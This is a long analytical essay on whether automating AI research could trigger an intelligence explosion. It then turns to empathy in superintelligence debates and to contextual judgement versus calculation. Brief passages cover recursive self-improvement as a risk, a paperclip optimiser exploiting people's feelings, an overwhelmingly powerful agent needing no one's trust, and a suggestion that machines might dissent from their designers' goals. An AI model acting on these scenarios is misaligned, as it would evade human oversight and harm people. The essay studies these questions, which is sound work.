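Chan and colleagues review the evidence on whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. They include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as independent academics. For r, they rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research to produce central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

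Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate from the central estimates that progress could be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation, if each doubling took about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

Their calculation also depends on a second number, λ, which describes how the pace of research changes with the number of researchers working at once. The simple model sets λ to 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues use the average historical estimate, 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This estimate is surprising, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's work, which should put λ below 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, each doubling would take about 82 per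 cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, but the forecast is sensitive to a number that nobody has measured well.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied, and some algorithms help much more on large computers than on small ones, so Ho and Whitfill may have overestimated r by crediting software with gains that came from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, so their result depends on whose papers count. Economists have tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an explosion would be.

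### Computing power and slow experiments

The growth model includes researchers as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A software-driven explosion would by definition have to happen without many more computers.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If testing an idea for a larger model always takes a proportionally larger experiment, Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. If researchers can instead learn what works from small experiments, a fixed stock of computers would support much more progress. They can already predict some properties of large models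 from very small ones, but the predictions sometimes fail, and there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.

Experiments also take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but with r = 2 the sixth doubling in the table's first row would take only about two months. Developers could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Genewein and colleagues add that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, particularly those involving the physical world.

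In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out how much such delays matter. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the extra research productivity that a small improvement in AI brings, after losses along the way, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If it is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later generations, and if it is below 1, they fade.

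An improvement can't affect the next system until that system exists, however much money and computing power a company adds. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and a successor takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50 per cent every six months. To speed up this growth, the company would have to shorten the development cycle or raise the reproduction number.

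Evaluation is another bottleneck, because a system that rewrites its own training needs a way to tell whether the result is better. This is easy when the test is whether a program runs, but much harder when the aim is general intelligence beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers, since self-improvement without a reliable measure of success could stall or make the systems worse.

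### Why greater capability is not enough

Some research tasks may take longer to automate than others. Suppose research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can do 90 per cent of them instantly. If the human researchers all move to the remaining tenth, they can do ten times as much of it as before, so research speeds up at most tenfold. If AI can do only half the tasks, the speed of research can at most double.

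In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a growth model around this problem. Standard models add up all research labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could always match one outstanding researcher. He finds this implausible, so he treats research as many different tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

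Greater capability is not enough for an intelligence explosion without greater efficiency. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. However many tasks AI learns to do, the laboratory can't produce more research than 10,000 researchers would, because the same computers have to cover all the tasks. To exceed that limit with the same computers, it needs more efficient software.

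Greater efficiency is not enough either, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, so his ceiling is higher than the tenfold one. With unlimited computing power, his formula gives about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone if AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, and about six times if it does half.

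An explosion in this model requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Each has a rate of return, roughly the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both rates must be above 1. Tadepalli measures the growth of capability mainly by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, which according to METR has doubled every four to seven months. His estimates are

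- 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22
- 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52

When he drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. It never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could prevent one even when both conditions hold. He also assumes that AI never becomes able to do *every* research task, and that the number of computers stays fixed. His model is more useful for showing what to measure. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and knowing the true rate would remove nearly half of the uncertainty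 in his model. By his estimates, news that an AI system can do more kinds of research is less likely to settle the question, though it attracts more attention.

Efficiency matters less at first if a company already has far more computing power than people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. If AI systems reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than they do today, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Whether so many would be useful depends on how much of the work they can do in parallel.

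### AI research by AI in late 2026

AI systems can help with AI research without forming a self-improvement loop, and such a loop can repeat without speeding up. There is strong evidence that AI is helping. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Writing code is only part of research, but Claude has also taken on more of the other work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

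OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI assistance in practically every part of the company, including to train and evaluate future models. But in OpenAI's tests in September 2026, GPT-6 still failed some research debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. Google says it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

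Each of these companies uses its current models to build the next ones, so a loop of some kind already exists. The loop involves data as well as code. Genewein and colleagues explain that a model can spend a long time reasoning about a problem, and developers can then train its successor on the best results. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by learning from games it played against itself.

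People remain part of the self-improvement loop. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet".

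Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a fixed procedure can keep producing better agents without itself improving. To find out whether the loop is recursive in the stronger sense, researchers would have to test whether each generation is better than the last at improving AI.

Evidence that the loop is accelerating is harder to get. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the best outside evidence so far, since METR had extensive access to the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One doubling also can't show whether the next will come sooner.

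In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

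The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to the speed of its research. Readers discussed this problem under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, who had tried to infer research speed from code output. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required as much of that work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise in output means that something else changed too. Perhaps AI also sped up the other work, or perhaps engineers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before.

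Companies have begun to publish other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released the history of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit on development. It doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, the source of much of their skill at coding and science.

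Even good measures of the pace of progress would not be enough to show whether a loop is self-amplifying. In Burtsev's model, a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices progress speeding up, and rapid progress can also come from greater spending alone. He also shows that several companies could together form a self-amplifying loop when none of them does so by itself. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains a further 0.4 from the other's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so evidence from only one of them could be falsely reassuring.

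Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing as it has recently, and projects of that length may need kinds of judgement that shorter tasks don't test.

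### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data.

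Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, some company researchers said that they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Some academics said that scepticism was part of their culture, and that a colleague who talked about an intelligence explosion might seem like a crackpot. More sceptical participants noted that the companies have investors to impress. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so this split may not hold among AI researchers in general.

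The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and AI has since passed or come close to some of the milestones that participants said would change their minds. One professor was waiting for a system that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and others for one that could work on a task for 40 hours. These milestones test whether AI can carry out research. Fifteen of the participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas and knowing which ones to pursue, and they often expected ideas and judgement to be harder to automate.

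## Empathy: missing, wasteful or useful

Growth models of AI research include researchers, computers and ideas, but not whether the systems doing the research care about anyone. Critics have made three complaints about how writers on superintelligence treat empathy: their definitions omit it, their models imply an optimiser would discard it, and their language leads people to value it less.

"Empathy" can mean two things. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what others think and feel. Empathic concern means being moved by how others fare and caring about it for its own sake. A confidence trickster who knows what a lonely widower wants to hear has plenty of cognitive empathy but no concern for him. A two-year-old who offers her teddy bear to a crying uncle is concerned about him but has little idea what would help. Cognitive empathy is a skill, whereas empathic concern works more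 like a final goal. By the orthogonality thesis, an agent could therefore have a great deal of one and none of the other.

### What the definitions leave out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes an exchange with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio interrupted her to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the computations that a brain does.

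Vallor accepts that brains may perform some kind of biological computation, but she was shocked that Bengio would not at first agree that human intelligence goes well beyond what current AI tools do. He returned to her question later in the session and seemed to want common ground, but she is still not sure what he believes.

Bengio and Vallor were partly addressing different questions. Bengio's reply is about what machines could ever do, and if he is right, a machine could in principle have both kinds of empathy. Vallor was asking what people overlook when they apply the word "superhuman" to systems that, in her view, feel nothing.

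Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean having human qualities to a greater degree. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning every person. Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than other people do. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and Vallor objects that this definition treats a person as a versatile machine for completing tasks.

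Part of this dispute is about the word "superintelligence". Bostrom uses it to describe performance, much as people call a chess program superhuman at chess without suggesting that it is more than a person.

Vallor has a stronger case against OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She says this excludes everything without a market price from intelligence. A nursery worker who calms a crying child does economically valuable work in that sense, but a father who does the same at home does not, though both use the same skill. The definition may suit a company deciding what to sell or a government forecasting unemployment, but it is a poor account of intelligence because it selects abilities by whether anyone pays for them.

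Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find similar choices in other definitions of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of intelligence could be neutral. The word both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is worth having. They don't consider this a flaw, but they object to presenting such decisions as purely technical, which hides them from people who might disagree.

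Most AI tests examine one system working alone. Testing systems among other agents would reward cognitive empathy more, because a system that misread those agents would do badly.

The other choice is the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis. They give Legg and Hutter's measure as one example. On this view, empathic concern cannot be part of intelligence, because it is about which ends to have. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that a different conception of intelligence could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and that people might prefer machines that can dissent from the goals their designers give them.

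The complaint that empathy is missing is weaker against Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his essay from the late 1990s, describes an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Outstanding social skills require cognitive empathy. His 2014 definition also covers cognitive empathy, because it refers to virtually all domains of interest.

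General wisdom is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's later views. Most people would expect a wise person to have some sense of what is worth wanting, which a machine that cared only about paperclips would lack. Such a machine might not qualify as a superintelligence under his early definition, which includes general wisdom. His later definition avoids the problem by mentioning only cognitive performance.

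Neither definition requires empathic concern, but that does not make such concern worthless. A strong swimmer need not be kind, for example, but a town hiring lifeguards may want both qualities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned people about superintelligence largely because it might not care about them, which suggests that they thought such care was important.

### Whether the talk changes how people see themselves

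Vallor's larger worry is about people. She writes that when someone points out in public that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, another person is likely to answer in all seriousness, "But so are we." If that were true, calling someone compassionate or just would be just a flowery way of describing the same calculation. She connects this attitude with the industrial habit of treating workers as slow, replaceable machines, which labour and human rights movements spent centuries resisting.

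Vallor supports this causal claim mainly with her own experience. The nearest evidence comes from the teaching of economics. In *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank (1988) argued that beliefs about human nature help to shape it. People who learn to expect selfishness from others become afraid of looking like fools and ashamed of their own generous impulses. An essay in Prospect reports that Frank and others found students of neoclassical economics much more likely to behave selfishly in psychological games than, for instance, astronomy students.

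One weakness of that finding is that selfish people may be more inclined to study economics. It also concerns a theory of how people behave, whereas Bostrom's readers learn that a machine might have no concern for anyone, and they could come away valuing human concern more. Vallor hopes for a similar effect, citing the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people took up cooking with new enthusiasm after the microwave oven arrived. She offers no measurements to show which effect is larger.

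In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that debates about a hypothetical catastrophe draw concern away from people who are suffering now, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors. He also blames the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good by careful calculation, for letting possible future lives outweigh the suffering of people alive today.

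Attention and money are limited, so this could well happen. But O'Sullivan grants that the European Union's AI Act, one of the laws he criticises, also tries to regulate present harms. And fear of human extinction is usually a form of concern for others, even if it is misplaced.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the ambition to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traces those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. It also objects that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything.

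Their historical argument is mostly about ranking people by intelligence and deciding whose lives and abilities count. These practices could erode concern for people ranked near the bottom. The argument does not show that everyone who uses the concept of superintelligence shares the attitudes of the people who first promoted it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, themselves critics of AGI, name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating the ideas they criticise as more uniform than they are. Bostrom, for example, departs from many definitions of AGI by including the combined abilities of firms, academic communities and even all of humanity when he compares machines with people.

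### Whether an optimiser would discard empathy

A paperclip maximiser that needed people to supply wire or leave its factory alone would benefit from predicting how they feel. It would therefore have reason to keep and improve its cognitive empathy, at least until people no longer affected its plans.

Whether empathic concern is inefficient depends on the goal. Spending an afternoon with a dying friend is inefficient if the goal is to earn money, but not if it is to keep him company. If an agent cares about people for their own sake, helping them is one of its goals.

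An optimiser that values other people's welfare for its own sake would have reason to protect that concern, just as Gandhi, in the thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. The standard model therefore implies that an optimiser might hold on to its empathic concern more firmly than people do, since people's concern can fade without any decision on their part. It would, however, drop kindness that had only been a means to an end, such as courtesy to a creditor it had finished repaying.

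Competition among many agents is a more serious threat. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what might happen if evolution continued without anyone guiding it. In one scenario, people have become software and can replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. They keep replacing parts until no conscious being is left, although the society remains intricate and productive.

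In another scenario, the inhabitants remain conscious but give up whatever does not help them compete. Bostrom mentioned love, friendship, humour and art among the things they could lose. These may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he saw no guarantee that they would remain worth the time and energy they take. Life might become unbroken, repetitive work.

Even a small cost of caring would make caring agents rare if competition lasted long enough. Suppose two equally numerous groups of agents reinvest what they earn. One group spends a little on caring for others and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on it and grows by 10 per cent. After 100 years the caring group would make up about 29 per cent of the total, and after 500 years about 1 per cent, even if no agent ever decided to stop caring.

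Bostrom presented these outcomes as catastrophes. He argued that preventing them might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could change the rules of competition so that the traits people value survive. But a body with so much power could also protect the wrong traits.

The complaint that models of superintelligence imply the loss of empathic concern is therefore partly right. Bostrom did describe a way this could happen, but through selection among competitors rather than an optimiser's decision to rid itself of a weakness. He also wanted to prevent it, so his forecast is not a judgement that concern is worthless. The forecast also depends on the factual premise that traits such as concern would put those who have them at a net disadvantage.

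### How a temper can save a briefcase

Frank gives a reason to doubt that premise. In his example, Smith is thinking of stealing Jones's $200 leather briefcase. If Jones pressed charges, he would get the briefcase back and Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but Jones would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court. Letting the theft go would cost him only $200. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no need to discourage future thieves. If he cares only about money and Smith knows it, Smith can safely take the briefcase.

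Now suppose that Jones has a temper, and would give up a day's earnings, or even a week's, to see justice done. If Smith stole the briefcase, Jones would end up $100 worse off by acting on his anger than by doing nothing. But if Smith knows that Jones would act on it, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones loses nothing.

Frank calls this a commitment problem, in which people do better if they can bind themselves to a later action that will be against their interests at the time. He theorises that emotions bind them in this way. Anger makes their threats believable, and guilt and affection make their promises believable.

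The Prospect essay describes another of his examples, which is closer to empathic concern. Two friends want to open a restaurant, where one will cook and the other will keep the books. Each could easily cheat the other. If both were purely self-interested and knew it, they would never open the restaurant, but two people who would feel terrible about cheating a friend can open it and profit.

This only works if other people can tell who has the right feelings. A blush can expose a liar, but Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a reputation for blushing is a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his book, he credits the economist Thomas Schelling and several later writers with the idea that irrational dispositions can benefit the people who have them. He sees his own contribution as explaining how others could detect these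 dispositions.

Frank uses "rational" to mean self-interested. In the instrumental sense, an angry Jones who values justice above a day's pay is rational, so the briefcase example is compatible with modelling people as maximisers of expected utility. It shows that an agent can end up better off, even financially, by caring about something other than money.

The theory also does not favour kindness over cruelty. Frank opens his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia whose feud lasted more than 35 years. Either side could have ended the killing by declining to avenge the latest attack. A vengeful disposition can protect someone's briefcase if others recognise the disposition and back off, but it can be ruinous if they are vengeful too.

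Some evidence supports the theory. *Emotions and the microfoundations of commitment problems*, a 2017 article in *International Organization*, reports that emotionally aroused people are less prone to commitment problems. But Collins (2012), in a largely admiring review called *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank's theory requires. Many psychopaths seem trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because people eventually find them out, reputation may matter more than blushes and other signs of feeling.

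The theory also has a philosophical difficulty. According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, Frank has to rely on a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", the idea that a rational person would adopt and keep to a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy, even when cheating would bring a gain. Critics have attacked this idea severely, because it is hard to explain why someone who adopted the policy only for gain would not abandon it once they could gain more by cheating. Real anger and guilt may avoid this difficulty, since people can't switch them off at will.

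As Collins explains, Frank's model predicts a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats. Cheats do well when nearly everyone is honest, because nobody bothers to check. When nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people take the trouble to find one another and prosper together. This bears directly on Bostrom's forecast because, if the model is right, competition would not eliminate trustworthy dispositions altogether, provided that detecting them did not take too much effort. In the example of the two groups, trust would have to add only one percentage point to the caring group's growth for that group to keep its share.

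### Emotion and the card game

Emotions might also help people make decisions that involve nobody else. According to the Prospect essay, the neurologist Antonio Damasio described 12 patients with damage to part of the prefrontal lobe in *Descartes' Error*. They had normal speech and memory and did as well on psychological tests as they had before the damage. But they had become emotionally flat, could not hold down jobs, and weighed facts so endlessly that they couldn't make up their minds.

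In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published an experiment that reproduced the problem in a card game. Players started with $2,000 in play money and drew 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card paid something, but some also carried a penalty.

| Decks | Payment per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
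| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually came to prefer C and D. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B.

In a 1997 study, the researchers also measured tiny changes in how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to draw from them, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The patients showed no such reaction. Some of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings mark some options as dangerous and so steer people away from them, an idea he called the somatic marker hypothesis.

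Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices were not evidence of a feeling that came before conscious knowledge. Another team had already changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and found that players sweated more before choosing the good decks. The sweating may reflect how much is at stake rather than whether a choice is bad.

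In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation of the patients' choices. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the heavy losses came sooner, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may have been reversing what they had learned, not missing an emotional warning.

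Damasio observed that his patients could no longer manage their affairs. This observation does not depend on the card game, and it is good evidence that people need the damaged part of the brain to run their lives. It is weaker evidence that they need emotion in particular, since the same injury may have impaired several abilities. The game also involves no other person, so it provides little evidence about either kind of empathy.

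### Doing the same work without feeling

In *The multiplicity of emotions*, Pfister and Böhm describe four functions of emotions in decision-making. Emotions inform people about pleasure and pain, speed up choices under time pressure, direct attention to what matters, and commit people to morally and socially significant decisions. These functions are a good reason to reject the idea that emotion only gets in the way of human thinking. A machine might perform the same functions differently. In the card game, a short program's running average for each deck would soon show that A and B lose $25 a card and that C and D gain $25.

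Commitment doesn't always need emotion either. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. Her promise not to is worthless, because once she is free she has no reason to keep it. Schelling's solution is for her to confess to something shameful, or let the kidnapper photograph her doing it, so that he can expose her if she talks. That threat makes her promise believable, whatever she feels about him.

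Software might have less gruesome options, such as enforceable contracts or letting others inspect its code. The paperclip maximiser that rewrote itself to value keeping promises acquired something like a conscience, but it still did not care about Alice, who lent it the machine.

The signals Frank described work because they are hard to produce without the feeling behind them. A chatbot's sympathetic words are not such a signal, because a language model can easily express sympathy to millions of people whether or not it has any concern for them. The words may still comfort someone and may show considerable cognitive empathy.

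Predicting feelings does not require caring about them. A system that could tell from a few messages that someone was lonely and frightened could use that knowledge to help or defraud them. Caring might make a system pay closer attention to people, but a fraudster also has a motive to pay attention.

The commercial value of empathic concern also depends on how much an agent needs other people. Frank's honest partners prosper because others can refuse to work with anyone they distrust, and Jones's temper deters Smith because Smith has something to fear from him. An agent with overwhelming power would not need anyone's trust and could take the briefcase without fearing Jones's anger.

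## Contextual judgement and its relation to calculation

Contextual judgement is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it when no stated rule or objective settles the matter. A two-year-old who offers her teddy bear to a crying uncle cares about him but misjudges what would help. A friend who knew that he had just lost his job and hated a fuss might talk to him about football instead, though no general rule about comforting people would recommend it. Some people think contextual judgement is a rough form of calculation, and others think calculation can't replace it.

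### Practical wisdom and cleverness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom". He observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but are not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which people learn about only through experience. Even a good law can give the wrong result in a case its author didn't foresee. A fair judge then decides as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle compared this flexibility to that of the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used to measure irregular stones, which bent to fit each one.

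Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has chosen. A practically wise person has good goals as well as effective means, but cleverness in pursuit of a bad goal is mere villainy. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is much closer to cleverness. Aristotle could therefore have accepted that a brilliant planner might care only about paperclips, though he would not have called it wise.

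### Deciding and choosing

Decades before Vallor objected to describing people as machines, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar complaint. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's remarks into questions. A user who typed that they were unhappy got a question about why. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some colleagues predicted that such programs would provide cheap therapy for everyone.

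Weizenbaum responded with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that instrumental reason can make decisions, but there is "all the difference between deciding and ...". Deciding is a computation that someone could program, whereas choosing depends on judgement. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book explains that people can use judgement to compare apples and oranges without first turning both into numbers.

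This contrast is partly compatible with expected utility theory. If a person's judgements about apples and oranges satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a utility function will describe those judgements, however the person reached them. Weizenbaum objected to a way of reaching decisions, not to consistent preferences.

He also attacked what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a technical one about means. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about his book of the same name, gives one of his examples. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested laying landmines over large areas instead. Their proposal solved a military problem but left aside the moral question that had troubled them.

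According to *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum took the term "instrumental reason" from the philosopher Max Horkheimer and his worry about calculation from Hannah Arendt. He quoted Arendt's remark that the officials responsible for American policy "did not judge; they calculated".

In a generally admiring review, *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus (1979) complained that Weizenbaum explained what was wrong with calculation without explaining what judgement was. Weizenbaum stressed that words and actions get their meaning from their context. But if good judgement meant staying within a familiar context, nobody could criticise a tradition or invent anything. Weizenbaum thought that inventors carry ideas from one context into another, so he needed to explain when this is a good idea and when it produces a misleading metaphor.

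The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith came closer to a positive account in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers do very well, and "judgment" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. In his view, a system that judges must defer to the world over its own picture of it, and must care whether that picture is right. Suppose a hospital's records list a bed as empty, but a nurse finds a patient in it. She knows that the record is wrong, not just that it conflicts with another piece of data, and that someone could be hurt because of it.

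Researchers can test part of this account. AI agents already check their assumptions against the world, at least in a limited way, when they run a program, read the error message and revise those assumptions. It is much harder to test whether a system cares about being right, or to say what it would do differently if it did.

### Whether machines can judge, and whether they should

Cantwell Smith's claim was mainly about ability. He thought the AI systems of his time could not judge, though he didn't rule out that some future machine might. Weizenbaum's best-known claim is about what people ought to do. He accepted that computers "can make judicial decisions", and that some of these might be correct, but he thought they would always rest on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Similarly, a juror who reached the right verdict by tossing a coin would still have wronged the defendant.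 *What computers shouldn't do*, another lecture slide, from the University of St Andrews, adds psychotherapy and battlefield planning to the tasks Weizenbaum would have withheld from computers.

One of Weizenbaum's arguments does depend on what machines can do. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that the restriction would lapse if somebody built a wise machine, though he doubted that anyone could. At a panel in Davos shortly before he died in 2008, he said of an imagined artificial companion, "She was never a child. She has no history." This is a real difference between people and machines, but it doesn't show that a machine must judge badly. A system trained on the records of many lives might draw on more knowledge of bereavement than a young doctor has.

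His argument about responsibility would apply even to a machine with excellent judgement. In 1972 he warned that when no person is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. For example, a prisoner refused parole can appeal against a judge's bad reasons, but he has no reasons to dispute if he is told only that the computer recommended the refusal.

This is a strong reason to keep decisions open to challenge, but a weaker one to exclude machines altogether. A hospital could make a named doctor answerable for each of a machine's recommendations she accepted, provided she had the time and information to disagree with it. Human judges can be tired or prejudiced, so refusing to use a more accurate machine would also harm some people.

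### Whether judgement is a poor substitute for maximising

Someone who believes that intelligence is a matter of maximising might say that people rely on judgement only because they can't do the necessary calculations, and that a superintelligence wouldn't need judgement because it could do them.

The economist Herbert Simon gave this view some support. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) he argued that people have neither the information nor the computing capacity to maximise. Instead, they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which he later called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. To maximise, they would have to estimate the probability of every future offer and the cost of waiting for it. Simon's theory of bounded rationality explains why people use short cuts, but it leaves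 open whether a more powerful mind would do better without them.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that simple rules can beat optimisation even with unlimited computing power. Calculation works well in roulette, where the probabilities are known, but in most of life people have to estimate them from limited experience, and a flexible method also fits the random noise in the data. Prediction errors can be divided into bias and variance, as in the study of whether AI models are a "hot mess". A simple rule may have more bias than a flexible one but so much less variance that it makes smaller errors overall.

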